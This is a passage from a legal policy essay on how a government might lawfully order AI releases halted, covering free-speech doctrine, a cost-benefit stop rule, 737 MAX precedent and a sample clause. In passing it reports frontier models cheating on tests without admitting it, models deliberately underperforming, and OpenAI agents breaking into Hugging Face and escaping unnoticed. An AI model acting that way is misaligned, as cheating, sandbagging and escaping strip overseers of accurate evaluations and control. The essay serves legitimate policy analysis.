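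The June 2026 order against Anthropic had many of the same defects, and it came from the same department under the current version of the same regulations. But *Bernstein* is weak authority because the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion less than five months later, in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999), so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. The government then loosened the rules, and the rehearing never took place.

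Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, won a more lasting ruling. He wanted to post encryption code on the website for his course on computers and the law. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate, and held that the First Amendment protects it. But the court held that judges should consider what the code does when weighing the government's interest in regulating it. It described intermediate scrutiny as the test but did not apply it. The court sent the case back because the government had just amended the export rules, and the trial judge first had to decide whether Junger could challenge the new rules as a whole.

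*Junger* also lets developers raise Judge Wilkey's objection in *Ethyl* as a constitutional argument. Under intermediate scrutiny, the government must show that the harm is real and that its rule will reduce it "in a direct and material way." Anthropic could have made this argument in June, when its tests suggested that weaker models could reproduce the exploit that had alarmed officials.

Lawyers disagreed about how far to take these rulings. *Encryption Source Code* (2000), a law review article, discusses an argument by Lee Tien, one of Bernstein's lawyers, that the First Amendment should presumptively cover all speech acts. *Pure Speech or Expressive Conduct* found that courts were instead moving toward treating software as conduct with an expressive side, which gets intermediate scrutiny. Later decisions mostly took that approach, upholding limits on software that unlocks copy-protected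 films and on files for printing guns. Code can therefore be speech, but the government can usually still regulate what the code does.

### Whether weights are code

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), by researchers at two organizations concerned with AI risk, examines the second premise. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms that engineers write to train a model, but not the weights. Engineers discuss algorithms with one another, but nobody reads billions or trillions of parameters to learn what a colleague thinks. They think weights are more like object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, and they read *Bernstein* as denying protection to object code. The case gives their view only limited support, however, because Bernstein had sued over source code.

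The comparison with object code also has a weakness, because a film stored on a computer is an unreadable string of numbers too, and the First Amendment clearly protects the film. A developer could argue that weights contain expression that appears when someone runs them, and that its staff chose much of the model's character and values. The government could answer that nobody at the company chose most of what the model will write, whereas a film's makers chose every scene. Courts have not settled this, and either side could win.

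A model's answers have a better claim to free speech protection. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect text that a person uses a model to produce, as they would if the person had used any other tool, but not to give the model rights of its own. Users may also have a right to receive the model's answers, since the Supreme Court has protected Americans' right to receive foreign propaganda.

In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida considered these arguments in a suit against Character.AI by the mother of a boy who had killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot. The judge let the company assert its users' free speech rights but was not yet prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. The ruling came early in a suit for damages, which the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. No appeals court appears to have decided whether weights or AI outputs are speech.

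### Whether the order targets content

An order to stop a model because it explains how to make a pathogen targets information, while an order to stop one because it can break into computers targets what the model does. Mark and Scher compare a rule against pathogen instructions to a ban on conduct, but they accept that the instructions would still be speech, so they advise lawmakers to prepare for strict scrutiny.

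The government can sometimes pass even that test. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training terrorist groups, even in peaceful ways to resolve conflicts. The government did not have to prove that the groups were about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher think a court would accept the danger of biological weapons as a justification more readily than the danger of humans losing control of AI, which some judges may find too abstract.

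*TikTok v. Garland* (2025) is more useful for a government that wants to close a whole service. Congress had required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or stop operating it in the United States, where it had about 170 million users. The Supreme Court assumed that the First Amendment applied but used intermediate scrutiny, because Congress's reason, keeping Americans' data from China, was unrelated to the videos. The Court unanimously upheld the law. But Congress had passed a specific statute after long study and given the company months to comply, whereas Anthropic had about 90 minutes.

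### Publishing, serving and acting

A developer's speech claim is probably stronger when it publishes weights than when it offers access through its own servers, though Mark and Scher treat the two alike. Like Bernstein, a developer that posts weights gives a file to anyone who wants to study, change or discuss it. An order against posting the weights forbids publication in advance, so a judge who considers weights speech might apply Stewart's test instead of intermediate scrutiny.

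A developer that serves a model keeps the file and sells access to it. The company and its users can still object that an order would stop millions of harmless conversations, but most users could turn to another model, and the order would not stop anyone from discussing AI. The free speech claim is weakest when a model acts as an agent. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face using text commands, but hacking is a crime even when it is done with text. In 2000, the Second Circuit denied speech protection to a program that told customers when to trade currency futures, because customers were supposed to follow its instructions mechanically. The same reasoning fits an agent whose text goes straight to another computer, but it fits less well if the agent writes and posts political essays.

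| Order | Probable level of review | How sure one can be |
|---|---|---|
| Do not publish research on how to build a model | Stewart's test for prior restraints | Fairly sure, since research papers are plainly speech |
| Do not publish the weights | Intermediate scrutiny if the reason is what the model can do; strict scrutiny or Stewart's test if it is the information the model contains | Unsure, because the status of weights is open |
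| Stop serving the model | Intermediate scrutiny, if the reason is what the model can do | Moderately sure after *TikTok* |
| Keep serving it but block answers on a subject | Strict scrutiny | Moderately sure |
| Stop an agent from breaking into computers | Ordinary review, with no special protection for speech | Fairly sure |

These levels of review give the government an incentive to write broader orders. An order that blocks only answers about pathogens interferes with far less speech than one that shuts down the whole model, yet it may face stricter review because it names a subject. A court could reduce the problem by counting the order's narrowness in the government's favor, since strict scrutiny requires a rule to be narrowly tailored.

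### Writing a rule that survives

Mark and Scher studied rules that would require approval before a release, and they think courts would treat such rules as licensing. When a licensing system restricts speech, it needs clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a court, and the government must justify a refusal. Mark and Scher also advise lawmakers to define dangerous information precisely. Borrowing tests from AI companies' own safety policies would help show that a rule is narrow. Above all, they advise Congress to assume that courts will give AI models strong protection, though courts may give less.

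The best reply is that safety rules cannot avoid affecting what models say. Training a model to behave differently in one area can change its answers in others. Mark and Scher acknowledge research in which models trained to write insecure code became malicious in unrelated conversations, and other work suggesting that safety training can worsen some political biases. A developer told to retrain its model before release might therefore have to change what the model says about politics, even if officials never mention politics. Officials who wanted such changes could also use a vague safety standard to bargain for them.

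This reply is persuasive against a requirement to retrain a model until an agency is satisfied. It is less persuasive against a short halt or an order that lets the developer choose its own fix, such as better security or checks on who gets access. Mark and Scher hope that understanding models better will reduce the side effects of training, but a court would have to judge the models that exist.

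Their advice also fits emergencies less well than routine approval. A sudden order against one named model looks more like the injunction in *Progressive* than like a license. In that case, the magazine had a hearing before a judge within a day of the lawsuit. The FRONTIER Act has fairly clear standards and puts the burden on Commerce. But because it allows only constitutional challenges to a provisional order, a developer that wanted to fight one in court would have good reason to argue that its model is speech.

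## Designing a legal trigger for AI releases

Anyone drafting a power to halt AI releases must decide what wording triggers it, what evidence satisfies that wording, who may act, how long an order lasts, who reviews it, whether the government pays compensation for mistaken orders, and when the developer may resume. These choices are easier to compare once it is clear when the benefits of halting a release outweigh the harms.

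### When a stop is worth its cost

A reasonable rule is to stop a model when the following is true:

*chance of serious harm during the delay × size of the harm × share the stop would avert > cost of the stop*

The delay is the time a full hearing would take, and the cost includes users' losses as well as the developer's. Judge Learned Hand made a similar comparison in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose, asking whether a precaution would have cost less than the probability of an accident times the damage. Judge Wilkey's objection in *Ethyl* affects the share of the harm that a stop would avert. If criminals could do the same damage with another model, that share is close to zero, and even a large danger does not justify the stop.

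Suppose a company serves a model that can help criminals attack power grids. The figures here are invented. A hearing would take 30 days, and officials think there is a 1 percent chance of an attack in that time, which would do $200 billion in damage. Stopping the model would only halve the risk, because some attackers would switch to another model, and it would cost $600 million. The expected benefit is 0.01 × $200 billion × 0.5, or $1 billion, which is more than the cost, so the officials should stop the model.

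| Invented chance of an attack in 30 days | Expected harm averted | Cost of the stop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | $100 million | $600 million | Do not stop |
| 1 percent | $1 billion | $600 million | Stop |
| 10 percent | $10 billion | $600 million | Stop |

The answer depends on whether the risk is above or below 0.6 percent. If the harm came from faulty brakes, officials could find out by counting accidents. For attacks that have never happened, they have nothing to count, and the estimates of two careful experts could easily differ by a factor of ten.

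The problem gets worse as the harm grows. If the attack would do $20 trillion in damage, the stop is worthwhile at any chance above about 1 in 17,000. Two experts who put the chance at 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 50,000 would disagree about whether to stop the model, and no existing test could show which is right. An official with other motives could also justify almost any stop by imagining a large enough catastrophe.

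The law can limit this by requiring evidence that the chance is real. A House committee took this approach in a 1977 report, which EPA quotes in its guidance on section 303. The committee wanted EPA to act "early enough to prevent the potential hazard from materializing," but not on completely speculative risks.

A three-day stop averts only about a tenth of the harm that a thirty-day stop would, so shortening the stop does not by itself make it easier to justify. But officials can use the three days to test the model, which may give them a much better estimate of the danger.

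For open weights, the rule has to count all the later harm from copies, because a hearing held after publication could not undo it.

### An estimate that was probably too low

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had to act on an estimate like this before the second Boeing 737 MAX crash. In October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed, killing all 189 people on board, after a faulty sensor caused flight software called MCAS to push the plane's nose down. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *Final Committee Report* describes a risk analysis from that December in which FAA expected more than 15 fatal crashes over the fleet's 30-year life unless Boeing fixed the software. FAA had already reminded pilots how to respond, and it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, which it expected by July 2019.

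The committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, said the FAA had "rolled the dice," according to Roll Call's *FAA review predicted fatalities after first Boeing 737 Max crash* (2019). The FAA replied that it had used the analysis to check its instructions to pilots.

The FAA's estimate of fifteen crashes in 30 years works out to one every two years, but it assumed a fleet of 4,800 planes, and fewer than 400 were flying. For the planes then in service, its figures implied roughly a 2 percent chance of a crash before July. Grounding hundreds of aircraft for seven months to avoid that risk would have been hard to defend on cost alone. The second crash came three months later and killed 157 people.

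FAA's estimate of the crash risk was probably too low, though the agency may also have been unlucky. It assumed that only one pilot in 100 would respond wrongly. In 2012, one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic." The committee found no evidence that Boeing had shared this with FAA. If one pilot in ten would respond wrongly, the chance of a crash before July rises to nearly 20 percent.

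### What could replace measured exposure

In pollution cases, officials can test a well or count fibers in the air. The closest equivalent for an AI model is a capability evaluation, which tests whether the model can do something dangerous, such as break into a practice network. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a study in which leading models outperformed PhD-level experts at helping to develop virology lab protocols. It also notes that some developers could not rule out dangerous biological, chemical or hacking abilities in their own models.

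These tests are a poor guide to how much harm will follow. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that test results are still hard to connect to real-world harm, partly because real tasks are messier than tests. Few evaluations involve representative numbers of human participants. Someone with an excellent protocol still needs a laboratory, materials and practice to carry it out, so a high score can overstate the danger.

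A low score can understate a model's danger. Testers see only what they manage to get out of a model, and attackers may get more. The Singapore report concludes that most risk evaluations tend to underestimate the worst case. The model can also distort the result. Perez cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026 in which every frontier model tried to cheat and none reliably admitted it. Perez also cites research that found models can deliberately underperform. A dangerous result is therefore better evidence than a reassuring one, provided the testers have checked how the model achieved it.

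Uplift studies come closest to what the decision rule needs. They compare what people can do with and without a model, which helps show how much harm a stop would avert. But large studies take months, while models improve from week to week. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes predicting uplift from ordinary test scores, using a formula fitted to earlier studies. As an invented example, suppose each 10-point gain on a biology test had meant that 4 more novices in 100 could complete a laboratory task. A new model that scored 20 points higher would then have a predicted uplift of 8 in 100. This method would quickly give an agency an estimate based on research. The estimate would be least reliable when the agency needed it most, for a model far more capable than any in the earlier studies.

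Safeguard tests measure how often people can get past a model's filters. They help estimate the chance of misuse, but mainly by methods the testers already know. For example, Anthropic blocked the June bypass, but that is little evidence that it could block the next one.

Incident reports are better evidence of real danger, but they come only after something has gone wrong. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) compares reporting deadlines. California requires a report within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU's voluntary code allows two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five for serious cybersecurity breaches. An attack that takes hours may be over before even the California report is due.

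A developer's own safety thresholds could also serve as evidence. Many companies promise extra precautions if a model reaches a defined level of ability. Perez reports that in August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model it was developing, had reached the "Critical" level for hacking. OpenAI paused internal work that did not meet stricter security controls and moved the model to isolated test environments, but continued developing it.

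A company would have little basis for calling a threshold unfair if it wrote the threshold itself. However, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives OpenAI only 25 percent for outside validation of its risk models, because the company approves them internally. Companies would also have a reason to write looser thresholds if crossing one could lead to a stop order. The law should therefore treat a crossed threshold as evidence of danger, while still allowing a stop order when no threshold has been crossed.

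### A power to demand information

The developer usually has the best evidence, as Boeing did. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) find that outside evaluators often get little time and limited access and information. They propose three levels of access. At the lowest, testers can only send the model requests and read its answers, with minimal information about how it works. The middle level adds partial access to the model's workings and substantial information. At the highest, testers can examine the model's internals and get comprehensive information.

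An agency needs the power to demand both existing test results and access for new tests. Developers could object that more access makes a model easier to steal. That is a serious concern at the highest level of access, but government testers could work on the developer's premises. Perez notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to give independent evaluators employee-level access, though only by contract.

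The demand also needs a penalty that matters to the developer. EPA got the overdue DCPA study by threatening suspension, and an AI agency could pause a release until the developer handed over its tests.

An agency can demand information only if it knows to ask for it. California and Connecticut now protect frontier developers' safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities. These protections could help an agency learn about tests that a company had not disclosed.

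### Where AI differs from pollution

Unlike most pollution, an AI model often does harm only when someone misuses it, so the trigger should expressly cover misuse. Otherwise a developer could argue that only the person who misused the model was responsible.

Because nobody can recall published weights, the trigger also has to treat publication itself as urgent, even if misuse may be years away.

AI agents can also act faster than any official, so Perez proposes limiting what they can do irreversibly, for example by holding large payments for a time before they become final. Stopping a system can be dangerous too. In 2013, firefighters in Quebec shut down a burning locomotive on a parked oil train. This eventually released the air brakes, and the train rolled into the town of Lac-Mégantic and killed 47 people. Halting an AI agent halfway through changing a hospital's records could also do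 harm, so officials should be able to require an orderly shutdown.

Pollution officials can often compare their measurements with an accepted limit, as EPA did for the wells near Trinity's foam plant, but officials assessing an AI model have no agreed benchmark. *FUSE* (2026), a proposal for a common testing framework, finds that existing tests of dangerous capabilities are specific to one company, cover only one capability, or produce results that testers cannot combine into a single profile.

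### Choosing the trigger and the evidence

Congress could reuse the phrase "may present an imminent and substantial endangerment." Judges have decades of experience with it, and under *Mallinckrodt* it covers serious harms even when they are less likely than not. But *Waste Industries* shows that the phrase would not limit the power to emergencies. Justice Brennan's opinion in the Pentagon Papers case also suggests that "may" would be too weak a standard for a judge who considered model weights to be speech.

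Alternatively, Congress could name the harms and require that they be likely to occur before a hearing could finish. The court in *Dow v. Blum* used that time limit, and the Supreme Court valued a specific definition in *Hodel*. However, the *Dow* court required a substantial likelihood of serious harm, which would exclude a 1 percent chance of catastrophe. A good compromise would name the harms but require only a "reasonable prospect" of them, as in *Mallinckrodt*.

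The agency could publish the test scores that would be enough evidence for an order. Officials in Birmingham acted quickly partly because regulations already set the pollution levels that called for action. But *W.R. Grace* suggests that the agency would need research to support each threshold. Developers could also train models to score just below it.

The other option is to let officials weigh all credible evidence, including expert opinion. The court in *Reserve Mining* accepted a physician's concern as grounds for a gradual remedy, and EPA's order against Trinity was upheld without proof that anyone was drinking contaminated water. This approach can also let officials act on weak evidence, as the criticized miscarriage study in *Dow* shows. Published scores would work best as a presumption. If a model crossed one, officials could issue a short-term order unless the developer showed that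 the score was misleading, and they could still act on other evidence. In either case, the evidence has to concern the specific model they are stopping. The government's problem in *Hornbeck* was a lack of such specific evidence.

### Who may act and for how long

Congress could require the agency to get a judge's approval before halting a release. A judge signed the Birmingham order within hours, and another stopped The Progressive's article the day after the government sued. But the judge in Denka's case had still not ruled after two years. An agency order avoids that delay, though it is hard to rule out retaliation when officials act alone and explain little, as they did with the June order. If a release may be hours away, the agency probably has to act first and have a judge review the order soon afterward.

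Neither arrangement helps if the agency does not want to act. Perez proposes that under the EU's AI Act, the authorities should have to make a reasoned decision within a fixed time when a company using a high-risk system gives them credible evidence. A similar duty might have shortened EPA's delay in Flint.

An order could expire on a fixed date or last until the danger ends. The mine closure orders in *Hodel* expired after 30 days if no hearing was held, which helped persuade the Supreme Court to uphold the law. With a fixed date, the government has to collect evidence, but a dangerous product can return to use because officials ran out of time. Superfund orders have no time limit, but a company can refuse one and get a hearing before it spends anything. An AI developer would have to obey before getting a hearing, so an expiration date that a court can extend is the safer choice.

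### Review and compensation for mistakes

The quickest review may be a hearing inside the agency. *Hodel* supports using one, and specialized hearing officers would come to know the technology, but they would work for the agency that issued the order. Congress could instead send challenges straight to a court. FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), which grounded the 737 MAX, gave anyone with a substantial interest 60 days to petition an appeals court but set no deadline for the court to rule. For AI, the free speech cases favor a court with a short deadline. *Love v. Thomas* is a reason to let the judge modify the order too, since under the pesticide law a judge could only suspend an order or leave it in place.

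Congress could choose not to compensate companies whose releases are stopped. In 2002, the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building near Lake Tahoe did not automatically entitle landowners to payment, so stopping a release for a few weeks without compensation would probably be constitutional. But an agency would have less reason to avoid mistaken stops if it never had to pay for them.

Under Superfund, by contrast, companies that comply with an order can recover reasonable costs if the order was arbitrary. A similar rule for AI would make compliance less financially risky. It could also deter an agency from issuing an order, because lost sales from a frontier model could reach billions of dollars. Congress could reduce that risk by covering the cost of extra tests and retraining but not lost profits.

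### How the 737 MAX returned to service

An order can list the steps a company must take to have it lifted, or it can last until officials decide the danger is over. A list tells the company what to do and limits bargaining, but *W.R. Grace* requires a reason for each step, and at first nobody may know what would fix the problem. An open-ended order gives officials time to learn, but in June one also let Commerce negotiate without having stated its conditions. For the 737 MAX, the FAA began with an open-ended order and later listed the steps.

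On the evening of March 12, 2019, two days after the second crash, the FAA still saw "no basis to order grounding the aircraft." The next morning, Boeing showed officials the flight paths from both crashes, overlaid. Investigators had also found a part in the wreckage showing that the wing flaps had been up, the position in which MCAS can activate. The FAA grounded the fleet at 3:00 p.m. In the order, it claimed only that "some similarities" made a shared cause possible.

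The FAA let planes already in the air land, and it could permit flights without passengers for tests and repairs. An order halting an AI release should similarly let all of the developer's staff keep working on the fix. The June directive did not allow this.

The grounding order didn't list repairs because nobody yet knew which ones the planes needed. FAA committed only to lifting the order once it was no longer necessary to address the emergency. FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2020) describes how the agency proposed specific repairs in August 2020, considered public comments, approved the new design on November 17, and lifted the order the next day. Each existing American plane still needed the repairs before it could fly, and the airlines had to complete new pilot training.

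The House committee found that the grounding also gave Boeing and the FAA time to find other problems. Wires ran too close together in about 12 places, and about half of the roughly 400 undelivered planes that Boeing inspected had debris in their fuel tanks or other interior spaces. The FAA refused Boeing's request to leave the wiring alone, and it didn't need to bargain because its regulations already required more separation. An AI agency without published standards should limit its conditions to the danger that justified the order.

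Before the planes could return, the FAA needed evidence that the repairs had removed the risk. Perez points out that it did not need the accident investigation to be finished. This standard makes sense for AI, because a developer may be able to show that a safeguard works long before anyone fully understands the model. But a 20-month halt would be far too long, since competitors would have made the model obsolete by then.

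### A sample clause and three tests

A short clause could combine these choices:

> The Secretary may order a developer to halt or limit the use or release of an AI model if two conditions are met. First, credible evidence must show a reasonable prospect that the model will contribute, including through misuse by others, to 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Second, waiting for a hearing could allow that harm or make the model impossible to recall. The order must state the evidence, how the order would materially reduce the danger, and what would end the order. It lapses after 21 days unless a court finds that the danger persists and sets a new end date. A court must hear any challenge within five days and may modify the order. The Secretary may also demand tests and access, and may halt release until the developer complies.

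A full statute would also need definitions, penalties and rules on compensation. The clause lets a court extend an order by finding that the danger persists, so the government would have a good argument that *Winter*'s four-part test does not apply.

The clause works best for a hosted model. Commerce could have used it against Fable 5 on the night of June 12, because a working bypass was credible evidence and officials could not yet know how serious it was. The order could have covered American users as well as foreigners. But Commerce would have had to explain how stopping this model would reduce the danger, and a judge would have heard any challenge by about June 17. If Anthropic had finished its comparison tests by then, the judge would probably have lifted or narrowed the order. Commerce would have needed separate evidence to halt Mythos 5, because the bypass concerned Fable 5's filters.

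Suppose next that a developer plans to publish weights on Tuesday, and its tests suggest that the model could help novices make a pathogen. The words "beyond recall" let the Secretary act on Monday, even if an attack is years away. If the developer publishes without warning, the clause achieves little, because it binds the developer but not the people who have downloaded copies. Congress would need to require developers to give notice before releasing a very capable model. The clause is also most vulnerable to a free speech challenge in this case, because a "reasonable prospect" of harm falls well short of Justice Stewart's test. A judge who considered weights to be speech could strike down the order.

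Internal use is the hardest case. The clause covers it, but the Secretary would have to know about the danger, and OpenAI itself did not notice its agents' escape in July. Even if the Secretary had known in August that OpenAI could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in Astra, that alone might not have been enough, since the appeals court in *Reserve Mining* refused at first to treat unknowns as proof of danger. In *Mallinckrodt*, a well-founded suspicion was enough to make the company pay for a study, so the Secretary would have a better argument for a limited order, such as one requiring isolation and more tests.

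The last sentence of the clause also fails to penalize a developer that refuses to hand over its tests but has no release planned. Changing "halt release" to "halt use or release" would fix this, but it would let the Secretary stop a company's internal work without any evidence of danger. A daily fine would be a milder way to make the developer comply.
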